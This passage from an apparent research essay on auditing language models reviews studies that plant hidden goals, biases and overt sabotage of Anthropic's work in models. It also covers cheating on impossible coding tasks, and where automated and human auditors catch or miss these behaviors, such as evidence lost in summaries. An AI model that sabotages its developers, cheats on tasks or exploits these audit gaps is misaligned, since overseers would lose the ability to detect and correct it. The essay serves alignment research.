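The rule requires the auditor to fix K in advance. An auditor who allows for 50 hypotheses but tests only 20 sets the threshold two and a half times too high. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, avoids most of this waste by using the number of hypotheses actually tested. But in its basic form, the model that proposes hypotheses receives only the earlier hypotheses, how often the program has tested each one, and a rough grade for the evidence. It does not receive what the target wrote or drew. This protects the statistics, but it also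 withholds the surprising facts that Peirce says a guess should start from.

Checking can also fail because the auditor chooses the wrong situation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) told automated auditors which behavior to look for and had them invent scenarios that might bring it out. One behavior was cheating on impossible coding tasks. For one pair of auditor and target, giving the auditor the abstract of an existing benchmark for such cheating and records of the target's behavior on it raised the average cheating score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

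The abstract alone produced most of this effect. The target model was the same throughout, so an auditor without the abstract could have cleared a model that an auditor with it would have flagged. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues described the cheating differently, and the extra material had no consistent effect on the other two behaviors. Even an auditor with the right hypothesis must also think of a situation that would test it, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall in CoinRun.

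### Asking a narrower question

An auditor can also start with part of the answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 medical models, each with a planted bias related to patients' race, gender or age. They told the auditor to look for a biased pattern of clinical reasoning and gave it ten answers that showed the bias. The auditor did best when the target often mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). In many of these cases, the auditor could probably have read the hypothesis in that reasoning.

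In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) asked a human auditor to decide whether each of five models was a saboteur. They had trained three of the models to undermine Anthropic's work without hiding it, and the other two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and the auditor then had two hours to decide. The auditor got all five right, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do about once in 32 tries.

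The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the sabotage by the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, many of which showed other misbehavior. The human found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. The agent had both the hypothesis and the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

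| Auditor | What it knew beforehand | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator | The target may have a hidden goal | Finding the goal | 13% of single runs |
| Wang and colleagues' auditor | The kind of bias, and ten examples of it | A close description, graded from 1 to 5 | Best on race, then gender, then age |
| Treutlein and colleagues' human auditor | Each model is a saboteur or benign | The right label | 5 of 5 |
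| Anthropic's test-building agent | The behavior itself | A test that separates models with the behavior from models without it | 88% of runs |

Auditors generally did better when they knew more beforehand, but the targets and tasks also differed, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the narrower question. To measure this, one would have to give auditors the same target with and without a list of possible answers. In AuditBench, for example, one could show the investigator all 14 behaviors, but it would have to pick only one, because ten different picks would include the right behavior 71 percent of the time by chance, more often than the best tool succeeded in the original experiment.

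### Goals that nobody planted

Someone who plants a behavior can describe it in a sentence, and that sentence becomes the answer key. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that in earlier work on models that explain their own behavior, researchers by construction asked about the same behavior they had trained. The paper instead studies changes that nobody intended when training the model. A goal that arises this way may not match any concept the auditors have. The CoinRun agent's critic valued a wall that its actor ran through, so no single phrase would have been a fully correct answer.

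The way researchers plant a behavior can also make it easier to put into words. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their targets on documents describing the behavior, an idea they took from Marks and colleagues. These targets were easier to audit than the ones trained on examples of the behavior. Auditors who search such training data, or get the model to continue raw text, may find a description of the behavior, which they couldn't do for a goal that arose by accident.

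Sheshadri and colleagues also note that such narrow training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, while a goal that developed gradually might be more diffuse. Their target models also kept any odd habits of the original model, so an investigator could find a real problem and get no credit for it. Wang and colleagues found that the training method affects what audits reveal, but not in a consistent direction. Audits revealed more about racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that were better at conversation.

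Several newer methods look for changes without the auditor having to guess where they will appear. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to possible next words before and after further training, and can find traces of the change even in text on other subjects. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how briefly training a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behavior even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Both methods could give auditors surprising facts they would otherwise miss. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating a feature that seems to exist only in the retrained model as a hypothesis that needs more validation, because the original model may have had the feature in another form.

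Auditors can find things that nobody planted. In tests of Claude 4 models, Anthropic's conversation-based agent found a tendency that the company named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But without a complete list of the models' tendencies, nobody can count how many the agent missed.

The size of that unknown number determines how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a harmful hidden goal, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If they find such goals 58 percent of the time, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 10 percent. If they find only one in ten of the goals that arise by accident, it lowers the chance to about 18 percent. AuditBench can provide only the first of these detection rates, because its researchers planted the goals.
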